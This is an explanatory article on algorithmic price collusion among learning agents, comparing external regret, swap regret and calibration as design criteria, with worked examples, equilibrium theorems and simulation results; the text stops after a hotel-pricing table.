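# Choosing a learning objective that keeps AI agents from coordinating on harmful outcomes: external regret, swap regret and calibration

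## How learning agents come to coordinate, and how regret and calibration are defined

A learning agent is a program that repeatedly makes the same kind of choice, records what each choice earns, and shifts towards the choices that have earned more. Firms use such programs to set prices and to bid for advertising space. When several of them operate in the same market, each agent's earnings depend on what the others do, and the agents can drift into a joint pattern of choices that is profitable for them but harms someone else, usually the buyer. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. Competition law does little to prevent it, because the law mostly targets explicit agreements and these programs make none.

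One proposed remedy is for an agent's maker to choose a learning objective that leaves the agent, in hindsight, unable to have earned much more over all the rounds by some simple change in what it did. External regret measures how much more the agent would have earned by playing one fixed action throughout. Swap regret measures how much more it would have earned by replacing each action with another wherever it occurred. Calibration is a test of the agent's forecasts of what the other agents will do. Researchers disagree about whether any of these is enough to prevent harmful coordination. Most of their theorems and experiments concern sellers who set prices.

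### High prices without an agreement

The question became urgent when Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two competing pricing programs in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive level, although they did not communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

In each period the two sellers set their prices at the same moment. Each makes its product at a cost of 1, and demand follows the logit formula, under which the cheaper seller gets a larger share of the buyers but not all of them:

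$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $p_i$ is seller $i$'s price, $a_i$ the quality of its product, $a_0$ the appeal of buying nothing, and $\mu$ a measure of how different the products are. In the baseline experiment, two sellers who each maximise single-period profit would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92. The programs could pick from 15 prices, ranging from just below 1.47 to just above 1.92.

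Both programs used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates, one for each combination of a state and an action. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, which gives 225 states and 3,375 entries. After each period the program revises the single entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

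The profit just earned is $\pi$, the new state is $s'$, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. The weight on future profit, $\delta$, was 0.95. Most of the time the program charges the price with the highest entry for the current state. Occasionally it charges a random price, but it does this less and less often until it stops.

Calvano and colleagues ended a run once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods, which took about 850,000 periods at a middling setting. The sellers captured 70% to 90% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit across the whole range of learning and exploration settings, and 85% in the experiment the team examined most closely. The share was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Later papers tend to quote the low end of the 70% to 90% range. For example, Nisan and Zerah (2026) give roughly 70% in *Domination-Avoiding Learning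 Agents Cannot Collude*. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later found that commercial language models also set high prices in the same kind of market.

### Punishment or statistical error

Calvano and colleagues looked for a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable, because high prices alone could come from badly tuned programs overcharging by mistake. After learning had finished, they forced one program to cut its price for one period, then let both continue. The rival cut its price too, in one example from 1.78 to about 1.54. A short price war followed, and in most cases both programs were back at their old prices after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost more in later periods than it had gained from the cut. When they removed the programs' memory,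 which made punishment impossible, profits fell to little more than the coarse price grid produces by itself. Lowering the weight on the future to 0.35 reduced the captured share to 16%.

But other researchers have obtained high prices from programs that cannot punish a rival. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, simulated two sellers of identical goods with a cost of 2 and a monopoly price of 10. The cheaper seller took the whole market, and a tie split it. The programs had no memory and ignored future profit. When each program revised only its profit estimate for the price it had charged, the median final price over 100 runs was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. When each program also worked out what every other price would have earned that period, all 100 runs ended at 2.13, just above cost. Learning theorists call the first kind of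 information bandit feedback and the second full feedback.

The error is easy to trace in a smaller market with the same rule. Each day, two sellers with no costs each choose a price of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. The lower price wins the one buyer, and a tie splits the sale. Suppose both charge 6 today and earn 3 each. Either seller would have earned 5 by charging 5. But a seller that last tried 5 on a day when its rival charged 4 earned nothing, and under bandit feedback that low estimate stands until the seller tries 5 again. If its estimates for the other prices are just as outdated, and the rival is in the same position, both stay at 6. Full feedback corrects the estimate immediately, because each seller can compute at the end of the day what 5 would have earned against 6.

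The underlying problem is that the program has a wrong model of its rival, which statisticians call a misspecified model. Q-learning was designed for problems with a single decision-maker, where the probabilities of an action's outcomes in a given state don't change. The low estimate for charging 5 is an estimate for days when the rival charges 4, but the program stores it as the estimate for 5 and keeps it after the rival changes its price.

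The same effect appears in auctions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning bidders without memory compete a million times for an item worth 1 to each of them. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, the average bid settled at 0.24, although the only equilibrium of a single auction has both bidding as close to 1 as the rules allow. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the loser's bid, they bid competitively. First-price bidders also bid competitively once they were told the lowest bid that would have won. Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it moved its display auctions to the first-price format.

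Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, give a theory of how such errors can keep two agents cooperating. In their simplest game, two players hold 2 dollars each and may put them into a pool, which multiplies the money by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 and divides it equally. Keeping the money pays more whatever the other player does. Two memoryless Q-learners nevertheless spend long stretches cooperating by putting their money in the pool. During these stretches, each agent's estimate of the payoff from cooperating is high because its partner is cooperating too. When one switches to keeping its money, the other soon does the same, and their estimates for keeping the money fall. Neither agent then cooperates often enough to learn that cooperating pays badly against a partner who keeps the money, so the estimate for cooperating stays high and soon exceeds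 the estimate for keeping the money again. Both return to cooperating at about the same time.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents experiment independently, but their mistakes are correlated because both sets of estimates are based on the same joint history. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that, for agents that start with equal estimates, a cooperative resting point exists when the agents experiment at random at a rate below $1-\sqrt{(2-g)/g}$. At $g = 1.8$ the threshold is two thirds, far above any rate a practitioner would choose. Whether the agents reach the resting point depends on their starting estimates. The effect disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed.

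Researchers still dispute which account fits the original experiment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues and got the same high prices and the same price war after a forced cut. They then froze the programs and found that forcing a seller to *raise* its price also set off a price war in 960 of the pairs. In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 states led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so the sellers would have returned after any disturbance. The strongest evidence against the punishment account is that a seller that planned its whole future course against its frozen rival could have earned 17.5% more on average. The one-period cut loses money, but better deviations exist, and neither program tries them. Sellers matched with sellers from other pairs lost 80%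 of their price elevation.

Calvano and colleagues, however, observed that after a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before recovering. They thought this made sense as punishment and not as a mechanical return to rest. The observation does not settle much, because a fixed path through 225 states can also pass through low prices on its way back. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained most of their pairs for a fixed two million periods. In the five pairs they trained by the original stopping rule, the gain from the best deviation shrank to 10.4%. Some recent work still interprets the learned policies as punishment. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats them as an implicit code of penalties and proposes to detect and dismantle it. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) uses "spurious" only for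 high prices among sellers without memory.

The audit seems to be better evidence of what the trained programs contain, because it checks every possible plan, while the earlier test checked only single price cuts. But which account is right matters less for choosing a learning objective than one might expect. Under either account, when two sellers hold a common price well above the competitive one, each would have earned more on any recorded day, *that day*, by charging somewhat less. The various kinds of regret measure missed earnings of this sort.

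### External, internal and swap regret

The stage game is the single round that the agents repeat, and its payoffs depend only on that round's actions. A best response is an action that earns the most against a given action, or mix of actions, by the other player. Two players are in a Nash equilibrium if they choose independently and each is best-responding to the other. In a pricing game, the equilibrium price of the stage game is the competitive price, and economists call any higher price supra-competitive. In the market with five prices, the competitive price is 2. At any higher common price, a seller gains by lowering its price by one step.

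Suppose that over $T$ rounds an agent plays $a^1,\dots,a^T$ while the other plays $b^1,\dots,b^T$, and let $u(a,b)$ be the agent's payoff in one round. External regret compares the agent's average payoff with that of the best single action:

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_{a'} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(u(a',b^t)-u(a^t,b^t)\bigr)$$

Some papers call this best-in-hindsight regret. Internal regret considers one replacement at a time. It picks out the rounds in which the agent played some action $a$ and asks what a different action $a'$ would have added in those rounds:

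$$R_{\text{int}} = \max_{a,a'} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\,a^t=a}\bigl(u(a',b^t)-u(a,b^t)\bigr)$$

Swap regret allows a replacement for every action at once. The rule $f$ assigns to each action the one that should have stood in its place:

$$R_{\text{swap}} = \max_{f} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(u(f(a^t),b^t)-u(a^t,b^t)\bigr)$$

Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because the permitted rules include those that send every action to the same $a'$. It is also at least as large as internal regret and, with $k$ actions, at most $k$ times as large, so if either swap or internal regret vanishes, the other does too. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, can therefore use "internal" as another name for swap regret. Papers on pricing audits call it "calibrated regret".

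The difference between external and swap regret is easiest to see in a pattern built to exploit it. In the five-price market, suppose both sellers charge 6 on the same third of days and 2 on the rest. Each earns 3 on days when both charge 6 and 1 on days when both charge 2, for an average of 5/3. If one seller had instead charged a single fixed price every day, while the rival's prices stayed the same, each of the five prices would have earned the following.

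| Price charged every day | Earned on days the rival charges 6 | Earned on days the rival charges 2 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4/3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5/3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The best fixed price, 5, would earn exactly what the seller earned, so external regret is zero. Yet the buyer pays 10/3 on average, two thirds more than the competitive price. The sellers pass this test because any fixed price high enough to profit from the days when the price is 6 loses the sale on the days when it is 2.

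Swap regret is calculated separately for the days when the sellers charge 6 and the days when they charge 2. On the days of sixes, a seller who charged 5 instead would win the whole sale and raise its payoff from 3 to 5. These days are a third of the total, so the average gain is 2/3 a day. No replacement for 2 gains anything, since every higher price loses to the rival's 2. Internal and swap regret are therefore both 2/3. If the sellers had charged 6 every day, as in the trap of stale estimates, external regret would also have been positive, because a fixed price of 5 would have earned 2 more each day.

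All three measures hold the rival's past prices fixed. They calculate what a price of 5 would have earned against those prices, ignoring how the rival might have reacted. A seller that keeps its price high for fear of a price war will therefore show regret even if its fear is well founded. This means regret can be used to test for collusion sustained by threats, and that an agent designed to look ahead, such as one using Q-learning with memory, has an incentive to act in ways that fail the test.

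### Calibration

Calibration is a property of forecasts. Suppose that every morning a seller writes down the probability that the rival will charge 6 that day. The forecasts are calibrated if the rival charged 6 on about a third of the days for which the seller wrote one third, on about half of the days for which it wrote one half, and so on for each number it used. A common measure of the error is

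$$\sum_{p} \frac{n_p}{T}\,\bigl|\,p-\bar{y}_p\,\bigr|$$

where $n_p$ counts the days with forecast $p$, and $\bar{y}_p$ is the fraction of those days on which the event occurred.

Calibrated forecasts need not be sharp. Against a rival who follows the pattern of sixes and twos, a seller that forecasts "one third" every morning is perfectly calibrated, and so is a seller that predicts each day's price exactly. If both play the best responses in the table, the first charges 5 every day, while the second charges 5 on the days the rival charges 6 and 2 on the others. Neither ever charges 6, because 6 is not a best response to any forecast. A price of 6 earns something only when the rival also charges 6, and on those days 5 earns more. When the forecast is that the rival will certainly not charge 6, a price of 6 is expected to earn nothing, while 2 is sure to earn at least 1.

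A seller has zero swap regret if it makes calibrated forecasts of the full distribution of its rival's price and always charges a best response to them. Calibration means that, across all the days sharing one forecast, the rival's actual prices occurred in the forecast proportions. The price the seller charged on those days was therefore also the best one in hindsight. The same holds for every other group of days, so the seller could not have gained by replacing one price with another. Calibration alone does not guarantee this, since a seller may forecast well and then ignore its forecasts.

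### Which regret leads to which equilibrium

When every agent in a game has low regret, their joint play has a known form. To describe it, game theorists imagine a mediator who draws a pair of actions $(a,b)$ from some joint distribution $P$ and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying after hearing its recommendation. For the first player this means that, for every recommended $a$ and every alternative $a'$,

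$$\sum_b P(a,b)\,\bigl(u(a,b)-u(a',b)\bigr) \ge 0$$

with the same condition for the second. A coarse correlated equilibrium asks for less. Each player must decide whether to follow the mediator *before* hearing anything, and its only alternative is one fixed action for good:

$$\sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\bigl(u(a,b)-u(a',b)\bigr) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a'$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

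The link between regret and equilibrium follows almost directly from the definitions. Hartline supposes that the mediator picks a past round at random and recommends to each player what it did in that round. A player that obeys earns its historical average on average, and its gains from disobeying are exactly the gains that regret measures. So all players have zero external regret if and only if the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and all have zero swap regret if and only if it is a correlated equilibrium. If the regrets shrink towards zero over time, the record approaches the corresponding set of equilibria. The theorem is about the whole record, so the agents may cycle for ever.

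In the five-price market these two sets are very different. The pattern of sixes and twos is a coarse correlated equilibrium, with an average price of 10/3, but the only correlated equilibrium is for both sellers to charge 2 every day. If the highest price that either seller ever charged in a correlated equilibrium were above 2, a seller told to charge it would gain by disobeying. If the rival sometimes charges the same price on those days, going one lower wins the whole sale instead of half and earns more. If the rival never does, the seller is always undercut and earns nothing, whereas charging 2 would earn at least 1. Sellers cannot gain by disobeying in a correlated equilibrium, so the highest price must be 2.

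### What one maker can guarantee

These theorems describe all the agents together, but a developer controls only one. A design target here means a property that the developer of a single agent can guarantee whatever the other agents do. The competitive price does not qualify, because a seller cannot stop its rival from charging 6. Nash equilibrium does not qualify either, because it depends on both players, and in general no efficient method for computing one is known. Hartline argues that any sensible regulation must require only what a single seller can guarantee, because a seller must be able to choose not to collude. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Hartline reasons that collusion takes two, so there must be "actions a single player can do to not collude".

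An algorithm can achieve low regret against any opponent. It has vanishing regret if its regret per round tends to zero on every sequence of payoffs, including sequences that an opponent chooses to make it fail. The algorithm has to randomise, because an opponent who can predict its next action can arrange for that action to earn nothing and for every other action to earn something. The exponential weights algorithm plays each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's past payoffs. With $k$ actions, payoffs between 0 and $h$, and a learning rate chosen to suit the number of rounds, its expected external regret per round after $T$ rounds of full feedback is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$. In the five-price market, where no seller can earn more than 5 in a day, this limit is about 0.13 a day after 10,000 days, whatever the rival does.

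Comparable guarantees exist for swap regret. The maker cannot guarantee the price the buyer pays through either kind of regret, because both equilibrium results require the other sellers to have low regret too.

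## The case for external regret and ordinary learning rules

Low external regret is the easiest of these guarantees to provide. The algorithms that provide it are decades old, take a few lines of code, and compete in most simulated markets. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner conclude in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* that the risk of algorithmic collusion is "often overstated". They note that most experiments use Q-learning, and they see no evidence that it is widespread in real pricing. If they are right, a developer who wants a competitive pricing agent only has to pick a standard algorithm and doesn't need stronger tests such as swap regret.

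### Multiplicative weights

The simplest learning rule, which Hartline calls follow the leader, plays the action that has earned the most so far. An opponent can keep the rule's earnings at zero by making a different action lead after each round.

Multiplicative weights, the more common name for the exponential weights algorithm, gradually shifts towards successful actions. Every action starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the algorithm picks an action with probability proportional to its weight. It then multiplies the weight of every action, including those it did not play, by $(1+\eta)^{u/h}$, where $u$ is the payoff the action would have earned in that round, $h$ is the highest possible payoff and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

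Hartline's example uses two actions, payoffs of 0 or 1, and $\eta = 1$, so an action's weight doubles whenever it would have earned 1.

| Round | Weights before the round | Action that pays 1 | Probability of playing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | first | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | first | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4 and 1 | second | 1/5 |
| 4 | 4 and 2 | second | 1/3 |

The algorithm earns 1.7 on average over the four rounds, against 2 for either fixed action.

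The bound of $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$ on external regret per round comes from tracking $W$, the sum of all $k$ weights. Write OPT for the total payoff of the best fixed action and ALG for the algorithm's expected total. After $T$ rounds,

$$(1+\eta)^{\mathrm{OPT}/h} \;\le\; W \;\le\; k\,e^{\eta\,\mathrm{ALG}/h}$$

The left side holds because $W$ includes the weight of the best action. The right side holds because $W$ starts at $k$, and a round in which the algorithm expects to earn $g$ multiplies it by at most $1+\eta g/h$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

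$$\mathrm{ALG} \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,\mathrm{OPT} - \frac{h}{\eta}\ln k$$

A high learning rate makes the algorithm overreact to noise, which adds a loss of up to $\eta\,\mathrm{OPT}$. A low one makes it slow to move away from its equal starting weights, which adds a loss of $(h/\eta)\ln k$. Since OPT is at most $hT$, the two losses balance at $\eta = \sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$. Adding them and dividing by $T$ gives the bound.

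The bound depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm, which is a large part of why the guarantee is easy to achieve. Increasing the number of possible prices from 15 to 1,000 raises the bound by about 60%. With 15 prices, the bound falls to 1% of the highest possible payoff after about 108,000 rounds.

Follow the perturbed leader fixes the naive rule and reaches almost the same bound, $2h\sqrt{(1+\ln k)/T}$. It gives every action a random head start before the first round, then always plays the action with the highest total. The head starts are large enough that one round's payoffs rarely change the leader, so the opponent's trick no longer works, and small enough to reduce the average payoff only slightly over a long run.

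### How these algorithms set prices

Nisan and Zerah ran both algorithms in the market of Calvano and colleagues, again with 15 prices, for a million rounds at a learning rate of 0.005. Two sellers settled at the competitive price when both used multiplicative weights, and also when both used follow the perturbed leader.

Both algorithms use full feedback, so this is not a clean comparison with Q-learning. Asker and colleagues had already found that full feedback alone brings the prices of sellers without memory close to cost. A million rounds would also take 19 years at one price change every ten minutes, the average reported for Amazon in 2018, though the sellers may well have settled much earlier.

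Experiments by Bichler and colleagues answer the first worry. They argue that sellers on large retail platforms usually learn only the profit from the price they charged, so they tested four algorithms designed for this bandit feedback. Exp3 is a version of multiplicative weights that divides each observed profit by the probability of having chosen that price, to make up for the rounds in which it chose a different one. Epsilon-greedy usually charges the price with the best record and sometimes a random one. Thompson sampling draws a plausible profit for each price and charges the price with the highest draw. These three algorithms reached the equilibrium price under all-or-nothing, linear and logit demand, whether or not the sellers were alike.

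The fourth algorithm, upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to its estimates for prices it has rarely tried, and it produced high prices when every seller ran the same version. It makes no random choices, so two identical copies try the same prices on the same days and neither observes what undercutting would earn. When Bichler and colleagues mixed different algorithms, prices fell quickly to the equilibrium. The high-price effect was also much weaker with more than three sellers. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee low external regret against every opponent, so this exception does not count against external regret as a criterion.

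### High prices with no external regret

It would be natural to conclude that low external regret is what keeps these sellers competitive. Nisan and Zerah proved that it is not. They used a simplified logit market in which sellers have no costs and the buyer always buys from one of them. A seller charging $p$ against a rival charging $r$ earns

$$u(p,r) = \frac{p}{1+e^{\,p-r}}$$

The competitive price is 2, and there is no highest profitable price for a cartel, because the buyer never walks away.

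Pick any target price $V$ above 2. On some days both sellers charge $p_L = V$, and on the others both charge a much higher price $p_H$. The probability of a low-price day is

$$q = \frac{p_H}{p_L+p_H}$$

which makes the two kinds of day contribute equally to average profit. Each seller earns $qp_L$ on average. Nisan and Zerah showed that this is a coarse correlated equilibrium whenever $p_H$ is large enough that $p_H^2e^{-p_H/p_L} \le p_L^2e^{-p_L}$.

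For a target of 3, a high price of 21 is enough. Both sellers then charge 3 on seven eighths of days and 21 on the rest, and each earns 2.63 a day. A seller's best fixed price would be about 18.2, which would earn 2.14. The best fixed price near the lower level, about 2.8, would earn only 1.70. The buyer pays 5.25 on average instead of 2.

The proof uses the fact that, in this market, no price earns as much as $r-1$ against a rival charging $r > 2$. A fixed price therefore earns at least 1 less than $p_L$ on low-price days and at least 1 less than $p_H$ on high-price days. If the fixed price is at most $p_H/p_L$, it is so low that high-price days add at most $q$ to its average earnings, which only cancels the shortfall on low-price days. If it is above $p_H/p_L$, it sells almost nothing on low-price days, and the condition on $p_H$ makes its earnings on those days too small to matter. Since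 $V$ can be any number, zero external regret puts no upper limit on the price.

An older result makes the same point for markets where the cheaper seller takes every buyer. In *Beating the Best Nash without Regret*, Ligett and Piliouras recount a 2010 proof by Nadav and Piliouras that two sellers without external regret can earn significant profits in such markets, even though both earn nothing in the only correlated equilibrium. The criterion does work in some markets where firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Nadav and Piliouras found that low external regret leads to the unique Nash equilibrium there under natural assumptions.

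*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the result for price competition to every demand curve that does not rise with the price. Two sellers with equal costs can each earn at least $1/(4e^2)$ of the monopoly profit, about 3.4%, while having no external regret. In the paper's computations, the best attainable share was about $1/e$, or 37%, for each seller.

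A short calculation explains this figure when demand is constant, costs are zero and prices can go up to 1. Suppose both sellers always charge the same random price $x$, so that each earns $U = \mathbb{E}[x]/2$. A fixed price $p$ would win the whole sale whenever $x$ is above it, so zero external regret requires $p\cdot\Pr(x>p) \le U$. The average price is then at most

$$\int_0^1 \min\!\left(1,\frac{U}{p}\right)dp = U + U\ln\frac{1}{U}$$

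Since the average price is also $2U$, $\ln(1/U)$ must be at least 1, so $U$ can be at most $1/e$. With $n$ sellers the average price is $nU$, and the same steps limit their joint profit to $n\,e^{1-n}$ of the monopoly level. This limit is 74% for two sellers, 41% for three and 9% for five. Maiti and colleagues also found that profit decays exponentially, with little left beyond five sellers. Low external regret may therefore be nearly enough by itself to keep profits low when many firms sell the same product at the same cost.

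All of these are existence results. The easiest way to produce the pattern of 3 and 21 is to have two programs follow a fixed schedule, each switching permanently to multiplicative weights if the other departs from it. Each program then has vanishing external regret against any opponent. Nobody would write such a pair without intending them to coordinate, but a regulator who required only low external regret would have to approve them. Ordinary algorithms seem to reach only a small part of the outcomes that low external regret permits. Ahunbay and Bichler (2025) note in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* that gradient ascent often finds the Nash equilibrium even where the set of coarse correlated equilibria is very large.

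### Mean-based learners

The defence of ordinary algorithms therefore has to rest on a property other than their regret, and one candidate is how they respond to past average payoffs. A learner is mean-based if, for some margin $\gamma(t)$ that shrinks to zero, it plays an action with probability at most $\gamma(t)$ whenever that action's average past payoff is more than $\gamma(t)$ below another's. Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate suited to the number of rounds is mean-based. If one action's total past payoff exceeds another's by $D$, the trailing action's probability is $(1+\eta)^{-D/h}$ times the leader's, and a steady difference in averages makes $D$ grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Follow the perturbed leader and Exp3 are also mean-based.

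The scheduled programs are not mean-based. In the five-price market, where their pattern uses prices of 6 and 2, a price of 5 has the highest average payoff, so a mean-based learner would soon charge 5 nearly every day and the pattern would collapse.

Two mean-based sellers in this market end up charging 2, because they abandon the higher prices one at a time, starting with the highest. Let $b$ be the share of past days on which the rival charged 6. A price of 6 would have averaged $3b$, a price of 5 at least $5b$, and a price of 2 at least $1+b$. If $b$ is at least a quarter, the average for 6 is at least half a unit a day below the average for 5. If $b$ is less than a quarter, it is more than half a unit below the average for 2. So whatever the rival has done, 6 has a clearly lower average than some other price, and both sellers almost stop charging it.

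Once sixes make up a negligible part of the record, the same argument applies to 5, with 4 as the price just below it. A price of 5 averages about $2.5b$, where $b$ is the share of fives, while 4 averages at least $4b$ and 2 averages at least $1+b$. So 5 trails the better of the two by about half a unit or more. The same then happens to 4, and then to 3. Each step takes longer than the last, because the old high prices have to shrink to a small part of a growing record before the next price falls behind.

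Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* for a market of the same kind with $k$ evenly spaced prices. If both sellers use mean-based algorithms with low regret, and the margin is $1/\sqrt{T}$, they charge competitive prices with probability close to 1 in every round after roughly $k^{3k}\sqrt{T\log k}$ rounds. With 20 prices, the fewest their model allows, $k^{3k}$ is about $10^{78}$. The theorem therefore establishes where prices end up, but the evidence that they get there at a practical speed comes only from the simulations. Bichler and colleagues proved that, under linear demand, mean-based sellers also converge almost surely to prices near the equilibrium, including with bandit feedback.

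### Domination-avoiding learners

Learning algorithms can easily lose the mean-based property. Multiplicative weights loses it if the learning rate declines over time, as it usually does when nobody knows how long the algorithm will run. An algorithm can also lose it by using additional information, such as yesterday's prices, and no algorithm that guarantees low swap regret has it. Nisan and Zerah looked for a weaker requirement that would still rule out collusion.

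Roughly, a domination-avoiding learner almost never plays an action that another action has beaten in nearly every round. The comparison counts how often one action beats another and ignores by how much. After $t$ rounds, an action $a'$ empirically dominates $a$ at level $\delta$ if $a'$ would have earned strictly more than $a$ in at least $(1-\delta)t$ of them. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for any tolerated error rate, there is some $\delta > 0$ such that the share of rounds in which it plays an action dominated at level $\delta$ eventually stays below that error rate. This must hold against every opponent.

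The pattern of 3 and 21 violates the requirement. A price of 18 would have earned more than 21 every day, including the days when the rival charged 3 and either price would have sold almost nothing. Yet the sellers charge 21 an eighth of the time and have no external regret.

Nisan and Zerah's main theorem is that in any finite game where all players are domination-avoiding, the players eventually almost never use actions removed by iterated elimination. This procedure deletes every action that some other single action strictly beats against everything the opponents can still play, and repeats until no more actions can be deleted. If $a'$ beats $a$ against every action that the opponents keep using, then $a$ can do as well as $a'$ only in rounds when an opponent plays an action it has nearly abandoned. The share of such rounds tends to zero, so $a'$ comes to dominate $a$ empirically, and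 the player abandons $a$. The other players then abandon any actions that this makes dominated.

In the logit market with two identical sellers, elimination removes prices from both ends of the list. If the highest remaining price is clearly above the competitive price, the next price down earns more against every price the rival might still charge. Undercutting by one step is least attractive when the rival also charges the highest price, because a seller facing a cheaper rival has a smaller share of buyers, and a price cut raises a small share proportionally more. Even then, undercutting raises profit, so the highest price is eliminated. By a similar argument, the lowest price is eliminated if it is clearly below the competitive one.

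If neighbouring prices are at most $\epsilon$ apart, only prices within $2\epsilon$ of the competitive price survive. The share of rounds in which domination-avoiding sellers charge any other price tends to zero. The grid of Calvano and colleagues has steps of about 0.04, so both sellers would end within about 0.08 of the competitive price of 1.47, far from the monopoly price of 1.92. On very fine grids, the surviving prices are within about $\epsilon$ of the competitive price.

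All mean-based learners belong to the class, and so do several that are not mean-based:

- **Swap-regret minimisers.** Suppose a learner keeps playing $a$ in 5% of rounds, although $a'$ has beaten it in 99.9% of them. Replacing $a$ with $a'$ would have gained something in nearly all of those plays, so the learner's swap regret cannot vanish. Low external regret gives no such assurance, because $a'$ might have done badly in the other 95% of rounds, when the learner was playing something else.
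- **Multiplicative weights with a decaying rate.** When the learning rate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the first 1% of rounds has 10% of the total influence on the weights. An action with a lucky start can therefore keep a high weight despite a poor average. But if another action has beaten it in all but a tiny fraction of rounds, the advantage wins out even when every exception came at the very beginning.
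- **Learners with finite context.** A seller might run a separate copy of a domination-avoiding algorithm for each of the 225 pairs of prices that could have occurred the day before. If one price has beaten another in nearly all rounds overall, it has also done so within every context that occurs often, and the rare contexts take up too few rounds to matter.

The last item means that memory alone does not explain why the original Q-learning sellers colluded. Nisan and Zerah attribute the collusion to foresight, meaning that the program will give up profit today to avoid a price war later. They regard this as the main limitation of their class, since a sufficiently clever agent will have reason to leave it. Foresight cannot be the only explanation, though, because the sellers of Asker and colleagues ignored the future and fell outside the class only because their estimates were outdated.

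### Where elimination falls short

The theorem helps only if the good outcome alone survives elimination. In the five-price market, elimination removes no prices. A price of 5 does not strictly beat 6 when the rival charges 4 or less, because both earn zero, and a price of 2 earns less than 6 when the rival charges 6. The other prices survive for similar reasons. Two programs could therefore follow the schedule of sixes and twos, with multiplicative weights at a decaying rate as the fallback, and both would be domination-avoiding. Mean-based learners and swap-regret minimisers still end at 2 in that market. Under logit demand, the wider class of domination-avoiding learners is safe too, because the higher-priced seller always sells a little, which removes the ties at zero profit.

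In some games, even mean-based learners have no actions to eliminate. Ligett and Piliouras describe a game in which three players in a ring each choose heads or tails. A player earns nothing for matching the player before it, 1 for playing heads when that player plays tails, and $M \ge 1$ for playing tails when that player plays heads. At the only Nash equilibrium, all three randomise and their payoffs add up to $3M/(M+1)$, which is always less than 3. Under the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, play settles into a cycle of six outcomes in which the payoffs add up to $M+1$. With $M = 9$, the players together earn 10 instead of 2.7. The higher payoffs harm nobody outside this game, but the example proves that players using ordinary learning rules can earn far more than the equilibrium payoff indefinitely.

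The other condition is that every player belongs to the class. Suppose one seller in the five-price market uses multiplicative weights, and its rival charges 6 on a random third of days and 2 on the rest, regardless of what the learner does. The learner settles on 5, its best price, and earns an average of 5/3 a day. The rival never sells at 6 but makes the whole sale whenever it charges 2, earning an average of 4/3 a day. Both earn more than the competitive profit of 1, and the buyer pays 3 on average. The rival is not domination-avoiding, since 2 now beats 6 every day, but it has no reason to change. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that something similar happens against any seller with low regret, and a rival facing a mean-based learner can sometimes gain still more by varying its prices over time.

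## The case for low swap regret

Low swap regret gives a developer two guarantees that low external regret does not. If every agent in a market has it, the record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, which in the five-price market means the competitive price. If one agent has it and faces a single rival, the rival cannot gain by changing its strategy over time to exploit how the agent learns. The rival may still do well by sometimes charging a high price as part of a fixed strategy.

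### What a change of action reveals

External regret compares an agent with one fixed action, so it is a weak test of an agent that has good reason to vary what it does. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district. Demand is higher during the week, every hotel knows what day it is, and charging more on weekdays is not collusion. But a hotel that varies its price this way can also overcharge every day and still earn more than it would have at any fixed price.

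Suppose busy and quiet days are equally common, and that one hotel would earn the following per room, given what its rivals charge. (The figures are invented.)

| Price | Earned on a busy day | Earned on a quiet day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| 100 | 70 | 45 | 57.5 |
| 150 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| 200 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

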